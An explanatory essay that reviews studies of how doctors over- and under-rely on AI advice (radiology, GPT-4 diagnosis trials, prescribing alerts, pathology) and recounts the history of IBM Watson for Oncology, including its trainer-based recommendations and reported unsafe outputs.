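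The results fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, when using the information correctly would have lowered them. In about 23% of readings, treating the AI as independent would have moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and the average error in those readings rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52%, it would have moved the estimate in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25%, it would have moved the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. Weighted by the number of readings, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

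This is good evidence that radiologists combined the information badly, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers compared only a few models of the radiologists' reasoning, and had not registered that analysis in advance. Another limitation is that the reference standard is expert opinion, though the main results held when the researchers constructed it in several other ways.

An oncologist could make the same mistake with a treatment recommender. If she remembers a regimen from a guideline that the program's developers also used, the program's agreement might reassure her, but it is much weaker support for the regimen than agreement between two people who worked from different evidence.

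Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would usually do better to divide the X-rays between the AI and the radiologists than to have radiologists read them with the AI's help. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, they calculate that a radiologist should read only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. But if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly, working with the AI would be the best option for many more patients.

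### Physicians who consult an LLM

Radiologists in that experiment received a set of probabilities, whereas a physician using an LLM can ask questions and read the reasons for an answer. This might make good advice easier to recognise.

The best-known trial found little benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Graders gave points for each diagnosis and for the evidence for and against it, much as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

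Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Even at the top of the confidence interval, access to GPT-4 would have raised physicians' scores by only half that much.

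The researchers had usable transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had consulted the chatbot. Some may have asked poor questions and never received the right answer, while others may have received it and dismissed it. Only the second case counts as under-use. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 92%. One of the researchers entered a carefully developed prompt with the full text of each case, whereas the physicians had to work out for themselves what to ask. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because an LLM readily lists every finding for and against a diagnosis, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may leave out some they considered. The model's 16-point lead has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 points.

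The trial took place in late 2023, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one might score higher alone, but physicians would still have to ask it the right questions and accept its answers. The trial by Qazi and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o, but every physician had access to the model, so it could not measure how much access helps. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial prompted by the 2024 result, tested a version of GPT-4 that its researchers had customised to work with physicians.

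Physicians gained more from GPT-4 when deciding what to do for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone. This task is closer to choosing a cancer treatment than diagnosis is, but the participants were generalists and the trial did not test cancer regimens.

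In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded what physicians thought before they consulted the model, which neither of the trials above did. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after receiving GPT-4's advice. For two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they questioned the model themselves.

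Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. If GPT-4's advice was always right, physicians corrected, on balance, about a third of their wrong answers in the first group and nearly half in the second, several times the rate among the dermatologists. The written advice may have been more persuasive than a mark on a slider, particularly when physicians could check it against a guideline.

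However, all four questions concerned one patient, and much of the improvement came from a single question. On that question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the answer the study counted as correct, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two to three days, the same mistake most of the physicians had made at first. That advice might have been less useful to physicians this willing to revise their answers.

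### When the pair beats the better partner

GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who used it, and the radiologists' AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists it was meant to assist. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from many fields and found a similar pattern outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

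People in these experiments generally did better with AI than without it. A non-specialist could therefore choose better breast cancer regimens with a good recommender than she would alone, but still do worse than if she had accepted every recommendation. One plausible reason is that spotting a bad recommendation takes much of the same knowledge as making a good one, so she will overrule some good ones.

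### Average reliance and well-matched reliance

The same doctors can trust AI sometimes too much and sometimes too little. A hospital that looks only at how often they accept the AI's advice may not notice.

Suppose a treatment recommender gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and two oncologists each accept 80 of its recommendations. One can tell good advice from bad, while the other accepts and rejects recommendations regardless of whether they are right.

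| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell good advice from bad | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cannot tell | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Average reliance, the share of all recommendations that a doctor accepts, is 80% for both oncologists, the same as the system's accuracy. Reliance is well matched when the doctor accepts the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones. The oncologist who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones accepts wrong advice for 16 patients and rejects right advice for another 16.

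Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to each accept or reject an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for 21 invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. The group rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones. Participants said they trusted the wrong recommendations less, so some evidently had doubts but accepted the advice anyway. This was a small pilot study with an unusually inaccurate AI, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

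Experiments that report what people did with both kinds of advice allow a rough comparison:

| Study | What it counted | Right or safe advice | Wrong or unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Recommendations the physician would not stop | 71% | 17% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Recommendations accepted | 84% | 50% |
| Goddard (estimated) | Answers switched to match the advice | 38% | 34% |
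| Küper and colleagues | Answers switched to match the advice | 10% | 14% |

The top two rows are not comparable with the bottom two, because a doctor can accept a recommendation she would have chosen anyway. The bottom two rows show that average reliance doesn't measure how well doctors tell right advice from wrong. Goddard's general practitioners changed their answers far more readily than the dermatologists did, yet neither group followed right advice much more often than wrong advice. The intensive care physicians, who faced extreme doses, were much better at telling the two apart.

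A doctor deciding whether to follow advice doesn't know if it is right, so she has to judge it by how plausible it looks and how sure she is of her own answer. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who were more confident in their first answers moved less towards the AI's, and that confidence was associated with accuracy. Relying on confidence is therefore reasonable, but it leads a doctor to reject good advice when she is confident and wrong, and she may follow bad advice when she is right but unsure.

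Persuading doctors to trust the system more would not solve this. Among the dermatologists, higher trust was associated with more switching to both right and wrong advice. If both switching rates had been 10 percentage points higher, the AI would have corrected about 138 more mistakes and caused about 57 more, raising overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. But the formula given earlier implies that the same increase would do harm if the system were less accurate than the doctors using it. An oncology department would struggle to tell which is more accurate because it has no ready-made reference standard.

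## When is following the machine a mistake, and what pushes doctors towards it?

A doctor who follows wrong advice may still have reasoned well. If a system is usually right and she is often wrong, accepting its answers may be the best she can do, even though she will then accept its errors too. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish this kind of deference from automation bias.

### When it makes sense to defer

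Suppose a decision has two options, and only one is right. A treatment recommender picks the right one for 88% of patients, and a doctor deciding alone picks it for 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is just as likely to be wrong about patients the doctor gets right as about patients the doctor gets wrong.

When the doctor and the system disagree, one of them must be right. The system is right and the doctor wrong for 0.88 × 0.30 = 26.4% of patients. The doctor is right and the system wrong for 0.70 × 0.12 = 8.4%. They therefore disagree about 34.8% of patients, and the system is right in 26.4/34.8, or about 76%, of those disagreements. If the doctor knows nothing else that bears on the case, she should follow the system.

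For a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the same two chances are 0.088 and 0.108. The system is right in only about 45% of disagreements, so this doctor should keep her own view. Under these assumptions, the better choice in a disagreement is the view of whichever is right more often, the doctor or the system.

Over 1,000 patients, the first doctor would disagree with the system 348 times. If she followed it every time, she would correct 264 of her own mistakes and give up 84 right answers, raising her accuracy from 70% to 88%. A non-specialist can therefore defer sensibly and still take on all of the system's errors. By Goddard's measure, the negative consultation, those 84 cases would put her automation bias at 8.4% of decisions. That is within the range of 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, so rates of that size do not by themselves show that doctors are reasoning badly.

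The result assumes that there are only two options. With more, the doctor and the system can give different answers and both be wrong. The chance that the system is right could then fall to about 69%, though following it would still be the better choice. The result also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly following the system did more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling it, the first doctor should overrule it despite the 76% chance that it is right.

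Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because doctors and developers learn from the same guidelines and some patients are difficult for everyone. Suppose the first doctor and the system are both wrong about 8% of patients, instead of the 3.6% that independence implies. They then disagree less often, and the system is right in about 85% of disagreements, which strengthens the case for following it. But their agreement is less reassuring, because an answer they share is right about 89% of the time, compared with 94% if their errors are independent. The doctor could also catch fewer of the system's errors. Of the 120 patients per 1,000 that the system gets wrong, she would have been right alone about only 40, down from 84.

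The assumption most likely to fail in a clinic is that the averages apply to the patient in the room. An oncologist may know from an old ultrasound report that her patient's heart is weak, and also know that nobody entered this into the program. The program may be right for 88% of patients overall, but it has no such record for patients whose most important test result is missing. Following it here would be a mistake, even if she should usually defer to it.

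In surveys, most doctors and students reject deferring to the machine as a general rule. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, reports 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of respondents said physicians would keep to their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. Asking a colleague is sensible if one is available. But a general rule of trusting one's own judgement suits only the doctor who is right 90% of the time, and it lowers the other doctor's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

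### A suggestion seen first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study, some physicians who had tried a decision-support system said they used its recommendation as the starting point for their own judgement. One said it immediately gave a direction for thinking about the case. Many others preferred to finish their own assessment before using the recommendation to question it.

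Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's suggestions influenced their 28 pathology experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. That is not obviously too much, because moving about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way, but Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate.

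The better evidence of anchoring comes from images on which the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. The AI's estimate still had a weight of 0.30 on these images, compared with 0.74 when it was closer to the truth. The experts seem to have distinguished good advice from bad, but this comparison probably overstates how well they did so. Someone whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better on a second attempt even without AI, and in the model that improvement would count as movement towards a good AI estimate. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the movement this explains. The study also did not vary whether experts saw the AI's estimate before or after making their own, so it cannot show how much the order matters.

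### Time pressure

The same experiment also tested experts under time pressure. In both the unaided and the AI-assisted round, each expert judged 20 images, half of them under a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, since direct DNA sequencing requires 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the share and sends a sample with too few tumour cells for testing, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong drug.

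In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, experts moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, although on average the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. Nineteen of the 38 happened under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent.

The countdown did increase the experts' reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The errors may also have become larger. When experts gave up a right answer, their new estimate missed the true share by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each average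 error comes from just 19 judgements that varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

A countdown on each image is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting. In some earlier experiments outside medicine, people relied on automation more when they were short of time, and in others less. It is plausible that a hurried oncologist defers more readily to the machine, but the evidence is weaker than the frequent warnings about time pressure suggest.

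### The effort of checking

A doctor may also accept advice because checking it is hard. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and rated how hard it was to verify the automation's output in each task. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although researchers outside healthcare had mostly held that it arises only when people do several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify.

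This pattern fits treatment advice well, because checking a chemotherapy regimen can mean reading a guideline, looking up the trials behind it and searching the patient's record for reasons not to use it. But the review compares different tasks in different experiments, so something other than the difficulty of checking could explain the pattern. Few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

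In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed how often 120 Australian medical students in an experiment looked things up while prescribing for invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. Sometimes the software warned of it, sometimes it missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and sometimes the students worked without warnings. The program included a drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that the warnings could be wrong and that the reference should take precedence.

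| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 47% | 8% | 77% |

Students looked up the dangerous drug about as often with correct warnings as they did without the software, but few looked it up when the software failed to flag it. The software therefore influenced which drugs they checked, and the missing warning seems to have reassured them about the dangerous one.

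But reduced checking explains only part of the harm. Of the students who opened the right reference when the software had missed the danger, 46% still prescribed the drug. Some evidently read a page that contradicted the software, and either missed the relevant line or did not act on it. Suppose students with wrong warnings had opened the reference as often as they did unaided, and the error rates of those who opened it and those who didn't had stayed the same. About 65% would still have prescribed the dangerous drug, which would remove only 12 of the 30 percentage points that wrong warnings added. The true reduction may be smaller, because students who looked things up may have been more careful in other ways.

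Overload, the explanation Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, doesn't seem to account for the students' errors. They made these errors about as often with three drugs to prescribe as with eight, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first report of the experiment, found that interruptions made no difference either. In another analysis, students who missed the dangerous drug reported a lower mental load than those who caught it. They may have found the task easier because they were leaving the checking to the software. If so, giving an oncologist more time would help only if she used it to check the recommendation.

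### Low confidence and limited experience

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the inexperienced ones, and the pathology study had a similar result. Rosbach and colleagues sorted experts into four bands, from less than five years of practice to more than 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each band of experience, so the most experienced would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Only two of the 28 experts had practised for less than five years, so the lower end of that comparison is uncertain.

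The experts rated their confidence in each estimate on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate went with a fall of 0.03 in reliance on the AI, a result of borderline statistical significance, while each extra point for the AI-assisted estimate went with a rise of 0.08. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the reassurance of having AI support may increase reliance. Reliance could just as easily increase confidence, because the experts rated their confidence when they submitted an answer, and someone who has just adopted the AI's figure may feel surer of it.

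*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong AI output more often. Much of this deference may be justified. A doctor who is right less often should follow the system more often, if her low confidence reflects her accuracy. Experience helps her only if it gives her better answers or a better sense of which advice to distrust.

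Researchers would have to give non-specialists a sign of the machine's error that they could understand in order to tell bias from sensible deference. A bowel cancer specialist may not know the best alternative to doxorubicin, which can damage the heart, but she can recognise a weak heart on an ultrasound report. If she sees the report and still prescribes the drug, her unfamiliarity with breast cancer does little to excuse the mistake.

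### Fluent wording

An LLM can present a wrong recommendation in the same confident, well-organised prose as a right one. Liu and colleagues warn that such models invent medical facts and state them fluently. *Black Box Warning* argues that doctors easily overlook these inventions because people tend to avoid mental effort. Neither work tested whether fluent wording makes doctors accept more errors.

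The nearest evidence comes from research on explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* cites earlier work suggesting that an explanation can make a conclusion look more rigorous than it is, so people check it less. But participants in its own study spent longer on a decision when they disagreed with the model and had an explanation to read. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies from several fields, concludes that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

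These findings do not isolate the effect of wording, because explanations also add information. To test wording directly, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same wrong regimen with the same reasons, written as terse notes for one group and as fluent paragraphs for the other. Fluent wording is a plausible cause of automation bias, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effort of checking.

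### Physicians who did not learn from their patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians an unusually good chance to discover an AI's errors by seeing how their patients fared. The physicians were asked to imagine treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients in random order, 30 of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the physician immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

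The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

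| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, this led them to withhold a useful drug. Each physician treated about ten fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients than of the others, so about five fewer patients recovered. In the second, they came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

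Following the labels also made the evidence against them harder to see. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. She would also have seen about 19 treated patients recover in that group and 12 in the other, because she treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients. A physician who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the recovery rate would conclude that the labels were right.

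Many physicians may also have mistakenly reported roughly the percentage of treated patients who recovered, ignoring what happened without the drug. That percentage was 70, and the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to it in both experiments. That mistake can't explain the lower ratings for "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often when treated, so the label must have influenced those ratings in some other way.

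Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable interpretation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their belief in the labels in the first experiment. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily hide a real difference of 20 percentage points, so a physician who began by trusting the labels had no decisive reason to stop. The defence is weaker in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could see that they recovered about as often as the treated ones, yet still rated the drug as moderately effective.

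The experiments do not show that the AI's authority caused the problem. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier version, where participants were members of the public and were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely in the first experiment, the only one that measured this. The task was also artificial, since real patients have histories and test results, and real doctors can do more than choose whether to treat.

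Learning from outcomes would be much harder in cancer care. The physicians in these experiments saw each result at once, their patients differed only in their labels, and in the first experiment the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. An oncologist may wait years to learn whether a breast cancer has returned, and her patients differ in age, tumour type and general health. Many would have stayed well after surgery without chemotherapy, just as most patients in the second experiment recovered without the drug. A run of good outcomes can therefore make an inferior regimen look effective.

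The differences between regimens are also likely to be small. Suppose 80% of patients on the recommended regimen are free of relapse after five years, compared with 85% on a better one. Even a randomised trial would need about 900 patients on each regimen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An oncologist who treated 30 such patients a year would need 60 years to see 1,800 of them. If she always followed the recommendation, she would have no patients on the other regimen for comparison.

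This also makes it harder for her to apply the rule about when to defer, which requires her to know whether the system is right more often than she is. She can't learn that from her own patients, so she has to rely on what others have measured.

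## Where does the promise of a cancer specialist's judgement for every doctor come from?

The promise comes mainly from IBM and from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, the New York hospital whose doctors trained Watson for Oncology. They offered to pass on the hospital's expertise to doctors who lacked it, and could cite a real shortage of cancer specialists. The program passed on the treatment preferences of a small group of leading oncologists. It did not learn which treatments had worked best for patients, although some of IBM's staff and customers spoke as if it had. IBM had discontinued the program by July 2021, but many doctors outside oncology now ask AI tools about cancer, and the case for these tools sounds much like IBM's.

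### The offer and the shortage behind it

Kyu Rhee, then chief health officer of IBM's healthcare business, Watson Health, made the company's case in *Addressing Barriers in Health Equity in Cancer with Technology*. Rhee (2018) wrote that most parts of the world lack specialists like those at the leading cancer institutes in New York or Los Angeles, but that IBM could "leverage the knowledge from oncologists at those institutions". Community doctors who have to treat many kinds of cancer would then be able to draw on specialised expertise when choosing a treatment.

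The doctors who trained the program wanted much the same. "We want cancer care to be democratized," said Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an investigation for the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted. He did not want doctors to be handicapped because they had not treated thousands of patients with a rarer cancer.

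Rhee cites a 2018 survey that found no clinical oncologists in eight countries, many of them in Africa, and too few in more than two dozen others. But a treatment recommender can address only part of the problem. Rhee also notes that about 57,000 Brazilian women were diagnosed with breast cancer in one year, more than half of them at a later stage. Software that ranks treatments is used only after diagnosis, and it can't help a patient whose hospital doesn't have the recommended drug.

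IBM also presented the program as a second opinion. In IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, an oncologist on the company's staff compares it to trusted colleagues, who sometimes change a doctor's plan and sometimes confirm it. The comparison assumes that the doctor already has a plan. A non-specialist may not have one, in which case the program supplies the first opinion. This is even more likely for generalists, such as those at the Mongolian hospital that used the program and had no oncologists.

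Others at IBM promised more. A sales representative claimed that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, according to Ross and Swetlitz. In June 2017 the chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC that Watson would be able to diagnose and treat most of what causes 80% of the world's cancer, according to a press article that Low (2018) reposted. But IBM built Watson for Oncology to share what specialists already know, not to discover new treatments.

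### From patient record to coloured list

A doctor who consulted the program got her answer in four steps:

1. Staff entered the patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week doing this and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". IBM said the program could also extract details from the text of patient records, but a clinician had to verify them.
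2. The program used these details, such as the type and size of the tumour, blood results and genetic mutations, to identify possible treatments and rank them.
3. It displayed its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange, and treatments it advised against in red.
4. It searched the medical literature and attached studies and background information, such as survival rates.

Accounts of the second step differ. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* reproduces an IBM illustration in which the program ranks treatments by the strength of evidence selected by Memorial Sloan Kettering. Ross and Swetlitz report that the ranking came entirely from training by the hospital's doctors, and that the literature search only added supporting evidence afterwards. Both descriptions may be roughly right for cases with good evidence, because Seidman said the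 trainers followed it. The trainers entered their own views when good evidence was lacking. Seidman called this "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience.

Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, noticed that the program's treatment rankings did not always match the published research. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that he normally used only when the cancer had spread there. It attached a study showing that taxanes worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, but it could not explain why it had recommended the drug for his patients.

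Kang knew enough to see that the study concerned a different group of patients. A non-specialist who opened the same study would find a real trial with a favourable result, and might think she had checked the recommendation. Some students in the Australian prescribing experiment followed the software even after opening a reference that contradicted it, and a study that appears to support the recommendation would be an even weaker check.

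### What the trainers taught it

Ross and Swetlitz watched a training session on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. They had to decide what the program should recommend when a cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy.

One option was to remove the bladder. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said this seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, was not associated with longer survival. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that there wasn't a randomised trial to support every decision, and that it was hard to know whether a treatment should be green without evidence. The doctors had to choose colours anyway. They went through many such scenarios, some with a lot of evidence and others with very little.

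A doctor using the program would therefore see the same green for a treatment supported by large trials and for one that three specialists had agreed on in a meeting. The difference matters when she disagrees, because she needs a strong reason to overrule a recommendation supported by several trials, but her patient's reasonable preference could be enough to overrule one based on the specialists' preference.

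In later sessions, the team planned to give the program real cases from Memorial Sloan Kettering to reinforce what the doctors had taught it. Even then, it would learn which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred for each patient, not whether the patient had lived or died.

There were good reasons not to rely on outcomes. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, told STAT that even 10,000 patients with lung cancer is not a very big number. If a hospital sorted that many patients by four stages, five genetic types and three histories of earlier treatment, it would have 60 groups averaging about 167 patients each, far short of the about 900 per regimen that the trial described earlier would need. Past records also mislead in a way that randomised trials do not, because doctors may give gentler drugs to frailer patients, who would have done worse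 on any treatment.

Copying specialists' preferences is a sensible way to build what Seidman described, if the aim is to tell a distant doctor what Memorial Sloan Kettering would do. But the program could then be no better than its trainers, except perhaps in consistency, and it would apply their habits in places where those habits did not fit. A hospital leader in Taiwan said that patients there often receive lower doses than Americans, to limit side effects. Danish oncologists thought the program relied too much on American studies, and one hospital dropped it after doctors there agreed with only about 33% of its recommendations.

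Hospitals could adapt the program. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, which follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, added local treatments to it. The hospital's specialists then reasonably saw little point in having the program repeat treatments they had just entered. Someone has to know the right local treatment before entering it, so the hospitals with the most to gain from the advice may be the least able to adapt the program.

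Keeping the program up to date took a lot of work too. Memorial Sloan Kettering had helped to train it since 2012, but by September 2017 it covered only seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, described how one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. The team then had to add the new literature and new cases to the program. Until they did, a doctor who relied on it might not know about a change that a specialist had already heard about.

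### What hospitals thought they were buying

People at some hospitals believed Watson's advice drew on much more than one hospital in New York. A chest cancer specialist at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of a hospital group in New Jersey said Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. IBM's staff encouraged this impression. When STAT asked about bias from having a single trainer, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, replied that "the sheer amount of data" removed it. IBM later said she had been speaking of Watson in general.

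Watson for Oncology's recommendations were more like the opinion of one respected colleague than a summary of patients' results from several continents. A doctor who thinks they reflect such results has reason to give them more weight than a colleague's opinion, so the misunderstanding could affect how far doctors defer to them.

IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products a hospital bought, and sometimes added consulting fees. A hospital with 500 new cancer patients a year would have paid $100,000 to $500,000 annually, before any consulting fees. There was little evidence that the program improved decisions. Ross and Swetlitz found that IBM had run no clinical trial and had published no scientific paper on how the program affected doctors and patients. IBM replied that it had worked with researchers and presented data at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals.

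Andrew Norden, who had recently left his post as a deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a trial first. He said nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes because their value is intuitively obvious, and he thought the same was true of bringing the best information to a medical decision. The comparison is weak because a parachute prevents an almost certain death and everyone can see at once whether it worked, which is not true of a choice between two chemotherapy regimens. Extra information also did not reliably improve doctors' decisions in the earlier experiments.

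By mid-2018, IBM said that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using its cancer products and that these had reached 84,000 patients. Some reports attribute those numbers to Watson for Oncology alone, but Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) reproduces a statement in which IBM's John Kelly gives them for three products together. Watson for Oncology must therefore have suggested treatments for fewer than 84,000 patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering did not use it for patient care, according to the article that Low reposted, but this is only weak evidence against the product because the hospital's doctors could ask each other for advice.

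### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson tried to build its own adviser, the Oncology Expert Advisor, with IBM. The partnership began in 2012, with leukaemia as an early focus, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* (2017) reports that the hospital and IBM announced the product in October 2013 and that the hospital had shelved it by the end of 2016.

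In January 2017 the University of Texas, which runs the hospital, published an audit that put the cost at $62.1 million. CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without the approval of the university's board. The auditors examined contracts and purchasing rules, not how the team had developed the system. The $62 million shows only that the project was expensive and badly run, though people often cite it as proof that Watson gave bad advice.

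Chin said her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. The hospital had also recently changed its electronic record system, and Watson did not work well with the new one, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). IBM stressed that this project was separate from Watson for Oncology. But any treatment recommender needs information about the patient. If the software can't read the record, a person has to type in the relevant parts, and could easily leave out an old ultrasound report showing a weak heart.

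### Unsafe recommendations and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017. The slides described customers' complaints and "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, the program recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. According to the slides, a doctor at Jupiter had told IBM that the hospital bought the program for marketing and could not use it for most cases. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises STAT's report.

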